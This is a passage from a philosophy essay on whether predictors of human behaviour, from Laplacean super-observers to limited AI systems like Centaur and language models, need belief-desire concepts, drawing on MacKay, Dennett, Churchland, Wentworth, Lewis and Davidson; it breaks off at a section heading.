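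Doing without truth raises a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Paul Boghossian argued that the case against the content of beliefs works equally well against the content of sentences. An eliminativist who accepted this would seem to be calling certain sentences false while denying that any sentence has truth conditions. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that she can reject the truth-conditional account of language and look for another. They admitted that the difficulty of finding one makes eliminativism implausible, but not incoherent.

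The same verdict seems right for Baker's charge, which doesn't prove that there are beliefs but does show how much a replacement would have to do. An eliminativist could avoid the charge by treating eliminativism as a research method, without declaring in advance that there are no beliefs. Slagle (2022), in *Against 'Against Slagle's Reading'*, accepts that this avoids self-defeat, but points out that it also leaves belief-desire psychology unharmed.

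### Porridge or prunes

So far the predictor has kept its forecasts to itself. If it announces them, it changes the people it is trying to predict. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay imagines someone about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. A super-observer knows the exact state of her brain and has unlimited powers of calculation. MacKay argues that even if her brain is completely deterministic, the observer cannot offer her an infallible forecast, because reading it would change the brain state he based it on. If he adjusts the forecast for the effect of reading it, he must then adjust for the effect of reading the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

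MacKay contrasted her choice with a sneeze. Someone about to sneeze can hear a forecast of it and be unable to help or hinder it. He proposed that this difference separates voluntary from involuntary actions. He granted that the observer could forecast her breakfast correctly if the observer kept quiet and knew everything that might influence her.

The argument doesn't depend on the endless allowances. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay explains that a forecast has a claim to someone's unconditional assent if accepting the theory and data behind it commits her to accepting the forecast. Forecasts of eclipses have such a claim. A complete description of the chooser's brain at the moment of choice is different, because whether she believes the description is itself a fact about her brain. If it describes a brain that doesn't believe it, it would become false if she believed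 it. The observer might instead find a description that would be true if she believed it. But rejecting that description would put her brain in a different state and make the description false, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. She therefore doesn't have to accept either description as she has to accept the date of an eclipse.

This argument works for complete descriptions of a brain, but a forecast of what someone will eat for breakfast is much less detailed. A man who has eaten porridge every morning for thirty years may eat it today whether he believes the forecast, disbelieves it or never hears it. If the observer works out that he will eat porridge in all three cases, the man has as much reason to accept the forecast as he has to accept one about an eclipse. As MacKay thought, anyone who hears such a forecast gets a fresh opportunity to make up his mind, but he may still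 make the same choice. The argument therefore applies only to choices that the forecast could change.

### When an announced forecast can be true

Some people will change their choice just to prove a forecast wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls such a person contrapredictive. The pleasure of surprising the predictor has to be worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. If porridge is worth 5 to her and prunes 3, surprising the predictor must be worth more than 2.

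Write 1 for porridge and 0 for prunes, and let *f*(*x*) be what someone eats after hearing forecast *x*. The forecast is true if *f*(*x*) = *x*, which mathematicians call a fixed point of *f*. For the contrapredictive person,

*f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*,

so she eats prunes if she hears "porridge" and porridge if she hears "prunes". On 0 and 1 this function has no fixed point. No amount of knowledge about her brain would allow anyone to tell her truthfully which one she will eat.

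| Listener | Hears "porridge" | Hears "prunes" | True forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats porridge regardless | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Does the opposite | Prunes | Porridge | Neither |
| Does as the forecast says | Porridge | Prunes | Both |

Forecasts about large groups are often easier to announce without making them false, because they can take any value on a scale. In 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for prices and other social events. Let *f*(*x*) be the share of the vote that a candidate gets after a forecaster publishes the share *x*. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the result cannot be below the forecast at *x* = 0 or above it at *x* = 1. If *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the two must be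 equal for some *x* from 0 to 1, and that forecast will be true even after everyone has read it.

For example, suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and some voters sympathise with whoever seems to be losing, so that

*f*(*x*) = 0.85 − 0.5*x*.

If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, the candidate gets 55. If he corrects this and announces 55, she gets 57.5, and if he announces 57.5, she gets 56.25. This is MacKay's chain of allowances for allowances, but here it converges on one number. The forecaster can also find that number directly by solving *x* = 0.85 − 0.5*x*, which gives about 56.7 per cent. He still needs to know how voters react, because the proof guarantees only that a true forecast exists.

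Scriven thought that his contrapredictive person could defeat statistical forecasts too. If the predictor says that she will choose porridge on *r* per cent of mornings, she can choose it on 100 − *r* per cent. He overlooked the case where *r* is 50, when her rule makes the forecast true. To defeat that forecast too, she would need a discontinuous rule, such as choosing porridge on 60 per cent of mornings whenever the forecast is 50.

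People who hear a forecast can help to make it true. One of the Gifford Lectures, *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, cites Virgil's description of a crew in a boat race who can win because they think they can. If the crew would win after hearing that they will win, and lose after hearing that they will lose, either forecast would be true, so a predictor could not choose between them on accuracy alone.

### Choosers who can work out the forecast

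Keeping a prediction secret does not always solve the problem, because people can sometimes tell what a predictor expects. In one of Scriven's examples, a motorist with a terrible record infers an insurer's prediction when it refuses him cover, and he may then take more care. Scriven also considers a chooser who knows all the predictor's data and can work out what they imply before she chooses. If they implied that she would eat porridge, she would eat prunes instead. So the data either do not imply what she will choose or imply something false, and the predictor cannot forecast her choice even in secret.

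David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven could not simply assume that the predictor and the chooser both have time to finish their calculations. Each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so the longer one takes, the longer the other needs.

Humans would have little chance of outwitting Nozick's Martians, because they could never repeat the Martians' calculations. Even tossing a coin would not help, since the Martians can predict the toss. But two Martians could not both win a game in which one tries to match the other's move and the other tries to avoid a match. So being able to predict humans perfectly from physics doesn't guarantee that a Martian can predict another Martian that way. This is a reason to think that Martians would need some other way of understanding each other, although it doesn't show that the intentional stance, which explains behavior by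 beliefs and desires, would work.

### Treating speech as sound

A predictor could deal with all these listeners without assuming that they understand anything. For each sound it might produce, it would calculate from physics alone how the sound would move the listener's eardrums and what her body would then do, and record the result in the breakfast table. It would also need a key that pairs one sound with a spoon entering the porridge and another with a spoon entering the prunes. A forecast is true if the key pairs the sound with the movement that follows.

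The difficulty posed by a person who does the opposite of what is predicted can also arise with a device that has no beliefs. An engineer could wire a lamp to a light sensor so that the lamp comes on when the predictor's screen displays "off" and goes off when it displays "on". The predictor could then never display a correct prediction about the lamp, and we can explain why without attributing beliefs or desires to the lamp.

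But the predictor has to get the key from somewhere. Any two sounds would do if the predictor only had to produce a match, but an announcement tells people something only if they take "porridge" to refer to porridge. A designer who speaks English can supply the key. A predictor that isn't given the key could try to work it out by simulating how English speakers use the two words, much as it could distinguish orders from other noises by simulating a stockbroker's clerk. In both cases the predictor relies on people's understanding of language without having to describe it as understanding.

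The same is true of learning from people. A predictor that didn't know when a train would leave could treat the guard's answer as a physical sign of the departure time, as we treat a thermometer reading as a sign of the temperature. It would have to allow for guards who lie, joke or mishear, which we would do by considering what the guard believes and wants. A Laplacean predictor doesn't need the guard's answer, because it already knows when the train will leave.

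### A predictor that only produces forecasts

A program might take in the physical state of a town and print where every body in it will be an hour later. Such a program has no opinions about itself and argues with nobody. Dennett's argument concerns beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate, and the program does only some of these things, and only in a minimal sense. Baker's charge does not apply either, because the program never denies that there are beliefs.

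Dennett considered intelligent beings with no use for communicating, predicting or observing. He allowed that such "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" might exist, but he could not see what would lead us to call them intelligent. He could say something similar about the program. But that would be a claim about what deserves to be called intelligent, and the program would still produce accurate forecasts without being called that.

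If the townspeople read the printout, the program has to account for the printout's effect on them. It can do this without viewing itself as a thinker, by treating the printout as one more physical cause. It can try out each possible text in its calculations and print one that would come true. If none would, it can print nothing, provided it has checked how people will react to a blank page.

Predicting its own workings in full would be harder for the program. As Takacs recounts, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that physical and logical obstacles prevent any physical system from completely predicting itself. But to choose a text, the program only has to calculate what would follow from each option, without first forecasting which one it will choose.

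Someone else might find it useful to say that the program believes a certain bus will be late. If they could predict its behaviour well enough by talking this way, the program would be a believer by Dennett's definition, even if it had no concept of belief.

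## What predictors with limited computing power come to represent

A Laplacean predictor has unlimited computing power, but nobody could build one that does. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections between them. If a simulation updated every connection a thousand times a second, it would need at least 10¹⁷ updates to simulate one person's brain for a second and 10²³ to do the same for a city of a million people. Someone would also have to measure all those brains first. An AI that uses its forecasts to choose its actions also has to compare many possible futures. To pick the best of a thousand things it might say to someone, it would have to simulate her a thousand times.

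Even a superintelligence would therefore usually have to leave out most of the detail. It might describe people in terms of something like beliefs and desires, or in better terms that no human has thought of.

### The case for a better description

Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better description. One of his reasons is that belief-desire psychology leaves much unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, memory, differences in intelligence, and the ability to catch a ball on the run or hit a moving car with a snowball. He thinks it is especially poor at explaining learning, because it describes learning as storing and manipulating beliefs, which infants must first learn how to do.

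He also complains that belief-desire psychology has not improved for at least 2,500 years. People used to apply it to nature as well, and meant it literally when they called winds angry or rivers generous. They have since stopped explaining most of nature this way, but they are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was. Finally, he complains that physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience are growing together into one account of human beings that so far has no place for beliefs and desires.

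Churchland admits that these failures do not yet prove the theory false. Several concern things that nobody uses the theory to predict. A fielder's desires explain why he is running after the ball, but nobody expected them to explain how he judges by sight where it will land. The lack of progress is harder to excuse, since even the theory's defenders don't think it is perfect.

Some philosophers infer from multiple realisation that belief-desire psychology is too abstract for neuroscience to replace. Churchland replies that alchemy could have been defended in the same way. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist might have argued that having this spirit just means being disposed to shine and melt, whatever a metal's atoms are like, so no discovery about atoms could refute alchemy. Churchland is right that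 being abstract does not make a theory safe, since this argument would have protected a terrible one. But he also says that alchemists owed their successes more to practical skills, handed down from master to apprentice, than to their theory. By contrast, people's forecasts about one another do seem to depend on which beliefs and desires they ascribe.

His most modest scenario for a replacement is the theory of brain states as "solids". He expects people to apply it using approximations because, as in astronomy, an exact account of everything relevant would be out of reach. The approximations would still give excellent predictions, at least in the short term. He is therefore hoping for a better summary of the brain rather than a record of every neuron. In his strangest scenario, people wear transmitters that connect their brains directly. He conservatively estimates that the nerve fibres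 joining the two halves of one brain can carry more than 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People whose brains were connected might give up language and understand one another as the two halves of a brain do now.

### The price of accuracy

Dennett agrees that neuroscience could predict some of what belief-desire psychology dismisses as noise, and he thinks a complete neural record would be bound to do so. But a more accurate method takes more calculation and works in fewer situations. Engineers give up some accuracy for easier calculation when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. Animals make similar tradeoffs. Dennett takes an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater just averages over an area with ants in it. Dennett allows that someone might find a general-purpose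 system more valuable than the intentional stance, but he is willing to bet against it.

This bet depends on the predictor being general-purpose. Dennett imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the crowd less than changing what they mean. Someone who predicts the crowd from what people believe can also predict what will happen if the owner makes the same offer on the radio, but a model of how the letters affect the eye would not help with that, however accurate it was.

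Extra detail sometimes improves a prediction. In another of Dennett's examples, two people have interpreted a woman called Ella for years, predicting her behaviour equally well, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. At least in the last seconds, events in her brain would support one prediction over the other, and Dennett grants that enough detail might have settled the matter earlier. Both interpreters ignore such detail to keep their predictions easy to make. A superintelligence could also ignore it most of the time, but examine one brain closely when a mistake would be terrible.

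Dennett's argument shows that any predictor with limited computing power needs, for ordinary use, a description of people that takes little computation to use. It gives less reason to think every predictor would use the same one. Dennett himself says the best trade-off depends on how quickly the user can recognise a pattern, how dangerous errors are and how much calculation the user can do. A predictor with a million times our computing power might use a description much more detailed than ours but still far simpler than a neural record. If Churchland wins the bet, it will probably be with a description of this kind.

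### When it pays to assume a goal

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a test for when to take the intentional stance. It starts from a way of measuring how well an agent gets what it wants:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number that the agent likes at least as much as the actual one).

Yudkowsky suggests treating something as a mind if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what one observes. Power here is measured in bits, so an agent that brings about an outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities has exerted about 20 bits of optimization. The statement about wants and power must shorten the rest of the description by more than its own length, and there must be no better description that leaves out goals. If a coin always comes up heads, for example, adding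 that it wants to do so doesn't shorten the description.

Suppose a predictor divides a town into 1,024 equally likely squares, and a commuter's car is in the same square at six every evening. Representing his goal of being home by six saves the predictor 10 bits an evening, but so does representing only that the car is always in that square at six. The goal becomes useful when something interferes. If the car breaks down, a predictor that represents his goal can still predict that he will come home by bus. Yudkowsky's general rule is that goals give the better description when repeated disturbances keep us from predicting the steps in detail, but we can still predict a narrow range of final outcomes.

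Yudkowsky points out that this depends on what the predictor knows. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance for human beings, because it could model the regularity of our brains "like moving parts in a machine". Nozick made the same point, but Yudkowsky applies it to a mind that someone might build. He does not specify how much detail the model would contain, and a model of the brain's regularities need not include every neuron.

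A superintelligence could follow more of the steps than we can, so it would have fewer occasions to reason from goals, but it would probably still have some. Even with a perfect model of a man's brain, it could not simulate his week without also simulating the weather, the trains and everyone he will meet. But it could reason from his goals to predict that he will be at his daughter's wedding on Saturday, with as little calculation as Dennett's Earthling needed to predict Mr Gardner's arrival.

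### What matters at a distance

The AI researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gives a more general reason to expect limited predictors to summarise. Most of the detail in any object makes no difference to things far away. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has some effect on the surrounding air, but the random motion of the air soon drowns it out. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about an object that is relevant far away, and if it doesn't much matter how far away one means. For a good summary,

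P(distant events | summary, further details) ≈ P(distant events | summary).

This resembles the relation between the stockbroker's order and his finger movements, which Woodward called conditional irrelevance. In Wentworth's account, the details become irrelevant because they get lost in noise from things the predictor has not observed. A Laplacean has observed everything, so he loses nothing to noise. Wentworth accepts that a simulation of every particle needs no summaries, because it carries all the information forward, but he does not expect real systems to have anything like that capacity soon.

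He finds support in neural networks. Networks that learned only to predict their data often contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Nobody told them to have one, and it appears in networks of different designs trained on different data. Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people's values are part of the information it summarises, much as a branching pattern is part of what "tree" summarises. He put the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some similarly simple way at about 70 per cent. Most of his doubt was about whether properties of things, such as values, work like the things themselves, and whether natural abstraction was the right way to think about the problem at all. (Finding the representation inside a particular system would be a further task.)

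The figure is a personal estimate, and the argument behind it doesn't single out beliefs and desires. People affect distant events through letters, purchases and votes, but also by spreading infections. Someone forecasting an epidemic might need to know a traveller's temperature but not her opinions. A predictor might also summarise people by their habits, without separating what they believe from what they want.

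A predictor with limited computing power that had to deal with many unfamiliar situations would gain a lot from representing beliefs and aims separately. Suppose a person might have any of a thousand beliefs about her situation and any of a thousand aims. A predictor that stored a forecast for each combination would need a million entries. One that listed beliefs and aims separately would need two thousand, plus the rule that people do what would achieve their aims if their beliefs were true. It would also learn faster. If it saw someone tell her that the bridge was closed, it could change one belief in its record of her and so revise its forecasts for every aim that involved crossing the river. It might still add tiredness, skill and other things that belief-desire psychology handles badly, and it might not draw the line between belief and desire exactly where we do.

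### Whether an AI's categories could be wholly alien

In 2022, Yudkowsky took a much more pessimistic view than Wentworth, writing that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use and that we should expect them to be extremely alien. If he is right, a machine might predict people very well without containing anything we could recognise as a belief.

Both sides of this dispute have since argued about an extreme case, an AI that predicts text by simulating quantum fields and has no category for human beings. Optimists think its strange categories would do little harm. If someone asked it whether a reorganised firm was still the same company, it could calculate what people would answer. It would have practised extracting people's words from its simulation constantly during training.

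Pessimists reply that training only rewards the AI for producing the right words. An AI that seems to have learned to predict a philosopher's opinions might instead have learned to predict the sound waves in his study or the contents of his computer's memory, and nobody could tell the difference while he was at his desk. After he left, the AI would still predict the sounds in the room perfectly, but its training would not have established what he would have said about a case he never considered.

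The pessimists are right that successful prediction does not determine what an AI has learned to predict. But people on both sides acknowledge that the example gives the AI almost unlimited computing power. An AI with limited computing power could not simulate the quantum fields in the philosopher's study for a whole afternoon. It would need a shorter description of what happens there, and it would be hard to leave the philosopher out of that description.

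Chess offers some evidence about a limited system that did not learn its categories from people. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could read many human chess concepts from the activity of its neural network. Researchers later found concepts in it that went beyond what chess players knew, and four grandmasters who studied examples got better at solving positions that involved them. This suggests that an independent learner may share many of our categories and also have new ones that we can learn. But chess is far simpler than human behaviour, and AlphaZero had the same rules and aim as human players.

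### Centaur

Some AI systems already predict people. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced one called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama, a language model from Meta that had learned to predict text, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out at different rates. Centaur receives the instructions and a record of the experiment so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. The extra training left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to only 0.15 per cent of the original number.

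The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. They also tested Centaur on experiments unlike those in its training. They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The table shows these averages converted back into a typical probability, the geometric mean of *p*.

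| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None available |

The specialised model for two machines was hardly better than guessing when there were three, so Centaur was more accurate there and also worked in a wider range of cases. Llama had no special training on these choices, but it did almost as well with new participants as the models psychologists had built to predict them.

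Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explanation. Participants in one experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. People had sometimes picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighed both considerations scored 71.7.

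In this task, the opaque model had no advantage once somebody had found the missing regularity, which is easy to state in ordinary terms. People want the better product, and they treat both the number of favourable opinions and the reliability of the experts as evidence of which product is better. Dennett would have expected this kind of result, although an experiment in which people read a few ratings is an easy case for belief-desire psychology.

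*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extended the idea by having AI agents design experiments and theories, with Centaur in place of human participants. Each experiment had 25 simulated participants, who made about 96 choices each. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people that had not been used to build them, and reported that theories developed from simulated data can generalize to humans.

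### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well, but they deny that it explains how people think. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that replicates behaviour also shares the mechanisms behind it. The journalist Cathleen O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics say Centaur can recall far more digits than any human and responds faster than any human can.

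A more specific criticism is that predicting someone's next choice can be easier than it looks. Suppose a participant plays two slot machines 100 times. The first machine is better for 50 rounds and the second is better after that. She notices after a while, so she plays the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. The rule "she will do what she did last time" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule's own predictions were used to choose the machine, it would stay with the first machine forever. The rule contains nothing like a belief about which machine pays better, and it predicts well only because it keeps receiving the choices of someone who has such a belief.

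Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both ways. For a game like the one above, they used artificial players that kept an estimate *V* of what each machine was worth and updated it after every result *r*:

*V* → *V* + 0.5(*r* − *V*).

If a machine with an estimate of 0.8 paid nothing, for instance, its estimate would fall to 0.4. Centaur predicted these artificial players' next choices better than Llama did. But when Namazova and colleagues let each model play by itself, Centaur adapted only weakly after the machines changed places, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's play looked more like that of the artificial players.

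They also used a task in which people play either one free round or six. People explore more when they have six rounds ahead of them, because they have time to use what they find out. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six rounds ahead. Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play the same task and judged it more favourably. Its average reward was 54.1, against 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options to a similar extent. The two teams used different measures, and a player can match people's average reward without improving from round to round as they do, but the teams still disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

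In a third task, which was not in Centaur's training data, players had to sort cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

These results make Centaur a poor stand-in for the physically detailed predictor. It has no information about anyone's neurons. Its input also includes the instructions, which usually tell participants what to aim for, so it doesn't have to infer what they want. Its failures matter too, because a predictor forecasting someone's behavior next month would not have her actual choices after every step.

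### Beliefs inside language models

To find out what a model like Centaur represents, researchers have to look inside it, because its accuracy isn't enough to show this. Several teams have looked for representations of belief in ordinary language models. In 2024, Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang gave models short stories in which a character may or may not know about some change. Using a simple classifier, they could tell from the models' internal activity whether a statement was true from the character's point of view and whether it was actually true.

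A classifier might pick up information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore altered the activity their classifier had identified, which greatly changed how well the models answered questions about what characters believed. This is much better evidence that the models use the representation than the classifier's results alone.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the mechanism in more detail in 2025. In their stories, two characters each change something, such as what is in a cup, and may not see what the other has done. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one story into its processing of another and observed how the answer changed. They found that the model tags each character, object and state with a kind of serial number, then uses these tags to look up what a given character believes. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, the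 model uses another tag to add what the observing character has seen to what she believes.

Systems with limited computing power come to track false beliefs without anyone labelling the beliefs for them, roughly as one would expect from Wentworth's argument. But language models learn from text by people who constantly explain one another in terms of beliefs and desires. A model could hardly continue a detective story without these categories, even if Churchland were right that they describe nothing in the brain. If the same text had constantly referred to vital spirits, the model would have learned to track those. Llama's success at predicting choices raises the same difficulty, and so does Centaur's, since Centaur is almost entirely Llama. These systems are therefore weak evidence about what a predictor would represent if it learned from neural data alone.

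### Predictors trained on neurons

Models that learn from recorded neurons come closer to what Churchland had in mind. In 2025, a team that included the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias described a network trained on activity in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. It could predict how the neurons would respond to kinds of images outside its training data, and it needed little new data to adapt to another mouse. The same year, other researchers published a test of how well models forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons across the brain of a larval zebrafish.

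These models predict what neurons will do next, or how they will respond to a picture. Neither project was meant to predict what an animal would do the next day, when tracking its goals might start to help. Nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. The models show that a network can learn general patterns in neural activity without descriptions in words, but they provide almost no evidence for or against beliefs.

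A better test would train a system on neural activity and bodily movements, with no text or psychological labels, to forecast what people do hours later in unfamiliar places. Researchers could then look for a simple part of the system that separated people who falsely believed a shop was open from people who knew it was shut. They could change that part and see whether the system forecast that someone would stay at home instead. If this worked for new people and new beliefs, it would be good evidence that limited predictors need something like belief. If the system forecast just as well but every such search failed, Churchland's hopes for a better description would look much more reasonable.

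Even this test would still involve some human psychology, because the people in it would ascribe beliefs to one another and act accordingly. A poker player bets according to what he thinks his opponent believes about his cards. To forecast the bet, the system would have to represent whatever in the player's brain keeps track of that belief. Similarly, the Martians would rely on a clerk's understanding if they sorted orders by simulating her.

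## Whether a complete physical model settles what a person wants

Suppose a predictor has a complete physical model of a woman, and her friend asks it what she would like for her birthday. The predictor can work out which gift would make her smile, but it has never had to say what she wants. Whether its model already contains the answer depends on how desires are related to physical facts.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asks how we could use all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of each particle in him, his physical history, and what would have happened in him if things had gone differently.

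Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another, not how anyone could find such things out in practice. He assumed that the physical facts settle this as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in their desires.

His answer relies on what he calls our general theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires, words and movements normally go together. He kept scientific discoveries out of it, because a theory that depended on them would no longer be about what we ordinarily mean by "belief" and "desire". He listed six constraints:

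1. Charity: Karl believes and desires what we would in his place, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.
2. Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does. Of the things he could do, he does the one with the highest expected value by his own lights.
3. Truthfulness: he tries to speak truly and expects others to do the same. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it when there is no lion.
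4. Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
5. Manifestation: unless he has a reason to deceive people, the things he is disposed to say express what he believes.
6. Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to start with Karl's beliefs and desires, treating Karl's speech as one more kind of movement. Once we know these, we can work out what his words mean.

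He admitted that the constraints sometimes leave the answer open. There may be no interpretation that fits all of them perfectly, and several compromises may do equally well. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, it would prove that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

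Lewis called this a credo, and accepting it does take some faith. By his own rule, the missing constraint would have to be a platitude about desire that everybody accepts but he forgot to list, rather than a discovery about the brain.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) concluded that it had been a mistake to interpret Karl on his own. In a given model of pocket calculator, a certain electrical state might store a certain number. If that state had unusual effects in one faulty calculator, we would still say the calculator had the number stored, because the state stores that number in others of its kind. Similarly, Karl might want fame even if the best interpretation of him alone would not include that desire. A predictor with a complete physical model of Karl may therefore also need to know about other people to determine what he wants. Lewis accepted that there is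 no definite fact about what Karl wants where the best ways of interpreting his kind conflict. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis's theory and attributes several common objections to misunderstandings of how it is supposed to work.

### A man whose physics is fully known

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought physics would help less. He imagined scientists who understand the brain perfectly and build a man called Art from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art is physically just like a human being. When a pin pricks him, he jumps and makes a sound like "Ouch!", and his makers can explain every detail of this in physical terms.

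Davidson accepted that each of Art's thoughts is some physical event. But to find out whether Art is angry, or believes that Beethoven died in Vienna, his makers have to stop thinking of him as a machine and interpret him as they would anyone else. Suppose they know exactly which patterns of light make him say "That's a whale". To know what he means, they must also know what he would say if he learned that the animal was not a mammal, which requires knowing what he means by "mammal". They have to interpret all his words and thoughts together, assuming that he is mostly consistent and mostly agrees with them. Davidson saw no reason to think that anyone could state these standards in purely physical terms.

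Davidson compared belief with truth. A rich language can describe each of its own true sentences, but it would contradict itself if it contained a term that applied to all of them and to nothing else. He thought that physics could likewise describe each case of a belief without being able to pick out the whole class. Other philosophers had argued from multiple realisation that no physical term could cover greetings, because a man can greet someone by bowing, winking or whistling. Davidson thought this a bad argument, since there are also endless ways for an object to acquire a positive charge, which is a physical property.

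Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, agreed that psychology does not reduce to physics but considered Davidson's argument unfinished. Logicians have an explicit theory of truth from which the comparison follows, but Davidson offered no such theory of belief. Suppes also saw little difference between inferring the structure of someone's beliefs and inferring how radioactive atoms decay, since nobody can observe either directly and both require subtle experiments.

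A Laplacean could still calculate what Art's interpreters would conclude about him, but he would be relying on their standards, as the Martians relied on the clerk's understanding of orders.

Davidson and Suppes had run experiments on decision making together, and such research shows how much an inference about desires can depend on assumptions about beliefs. Suppose a woman values $4 and a ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads equally. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she must think the chance of heads is 40 per cent. If she thinks it is 50 per cent, then $4 must be worth half as much to her as $10. Some early experimenters assumed that people knew the odds and calculated what money was worth to them. Others used similar bets but assumed what money was worth to people and calculated what they thought the odds were.

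Frank Ramsey had already found a way round this in 1926. If the woman wants the $10 but doesn't care whether she wins it on heads or on tails, she must think the two equally likely, whatever money is worth to her. The experimenter can then use the coin to measure her desires. But this works only if she always chooses the option with the highest expected value. If she bets on heads out of superstition, the experimenter will get both her beliefs and her desires wrong.

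### Ella's two interpreters

Davidson thought that the difference between two correct interpretations of a person is as harmless as the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dennett thinks it can be more serious, and uses Ella's interpreters, Brown and Jones, to explain why.

Suppose Brown and Jones each make 100 predictions about Ella. They agree on 88, and 80 of those come true. They disagree on the other 12, and each is right six times, so each gets 86 right in total. In one of the 12, Brown predicted that Ella would order steak and Jones predicted lobster, and she ordered lobster. Each man treats his own failures as noise. Dennett supposes that neither man's successes follow a pattern the other could use to improve. If Jones were always right about food, for example, Brown could improve by copying his predictions about food.

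Suppose that Ella kills herself, as Brown alone predicted. Dennett denies that this would show that Brown had understood her and Jones had not, though people would naturally say so. Jones can count her death as one of his misses, and he is no more evasive than Brown was about the lobster. Dennett still thinks that some interpretations are simply wrong, such as the claim that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil and so did not believe the gun was loaded. But if two interpretations are equally compact and equally reliable in the long run, he thinks that "no deeper fact of the matter" makes one of them a description of her real beliefs.

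A realist like Fodor would look for that deeper fact in her brain. If an intention is a structure in the brain, Ella either had that structure in the weeks before her death or did not, and a complete physical model would show which. Dennett does not rule out such structures, but he thinks belief-desire psychology could work as well as it does without them. In that case, there might be nothing for the model to show.

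Lewis's credo does not settle the matter in the realist's favour. Neither interpretation of Ella fits perfectly, so Lewis could treat her like the compulsive thief. A Laplacean would have known that she was going to pull the trigger, but he might still have no answer to whether she had meant to for weeks or had acted on a passing impulse.

In a footnote, Dennett mentions a purer case. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, but they take it for two different computing machines, each of which sometimes makes errors. They disagree only about which of its actions are errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to which machine it really is. If the same is true of people, two conflicting accounts of someone's desires might agree about everything she will ever do.

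### Ann and the cake

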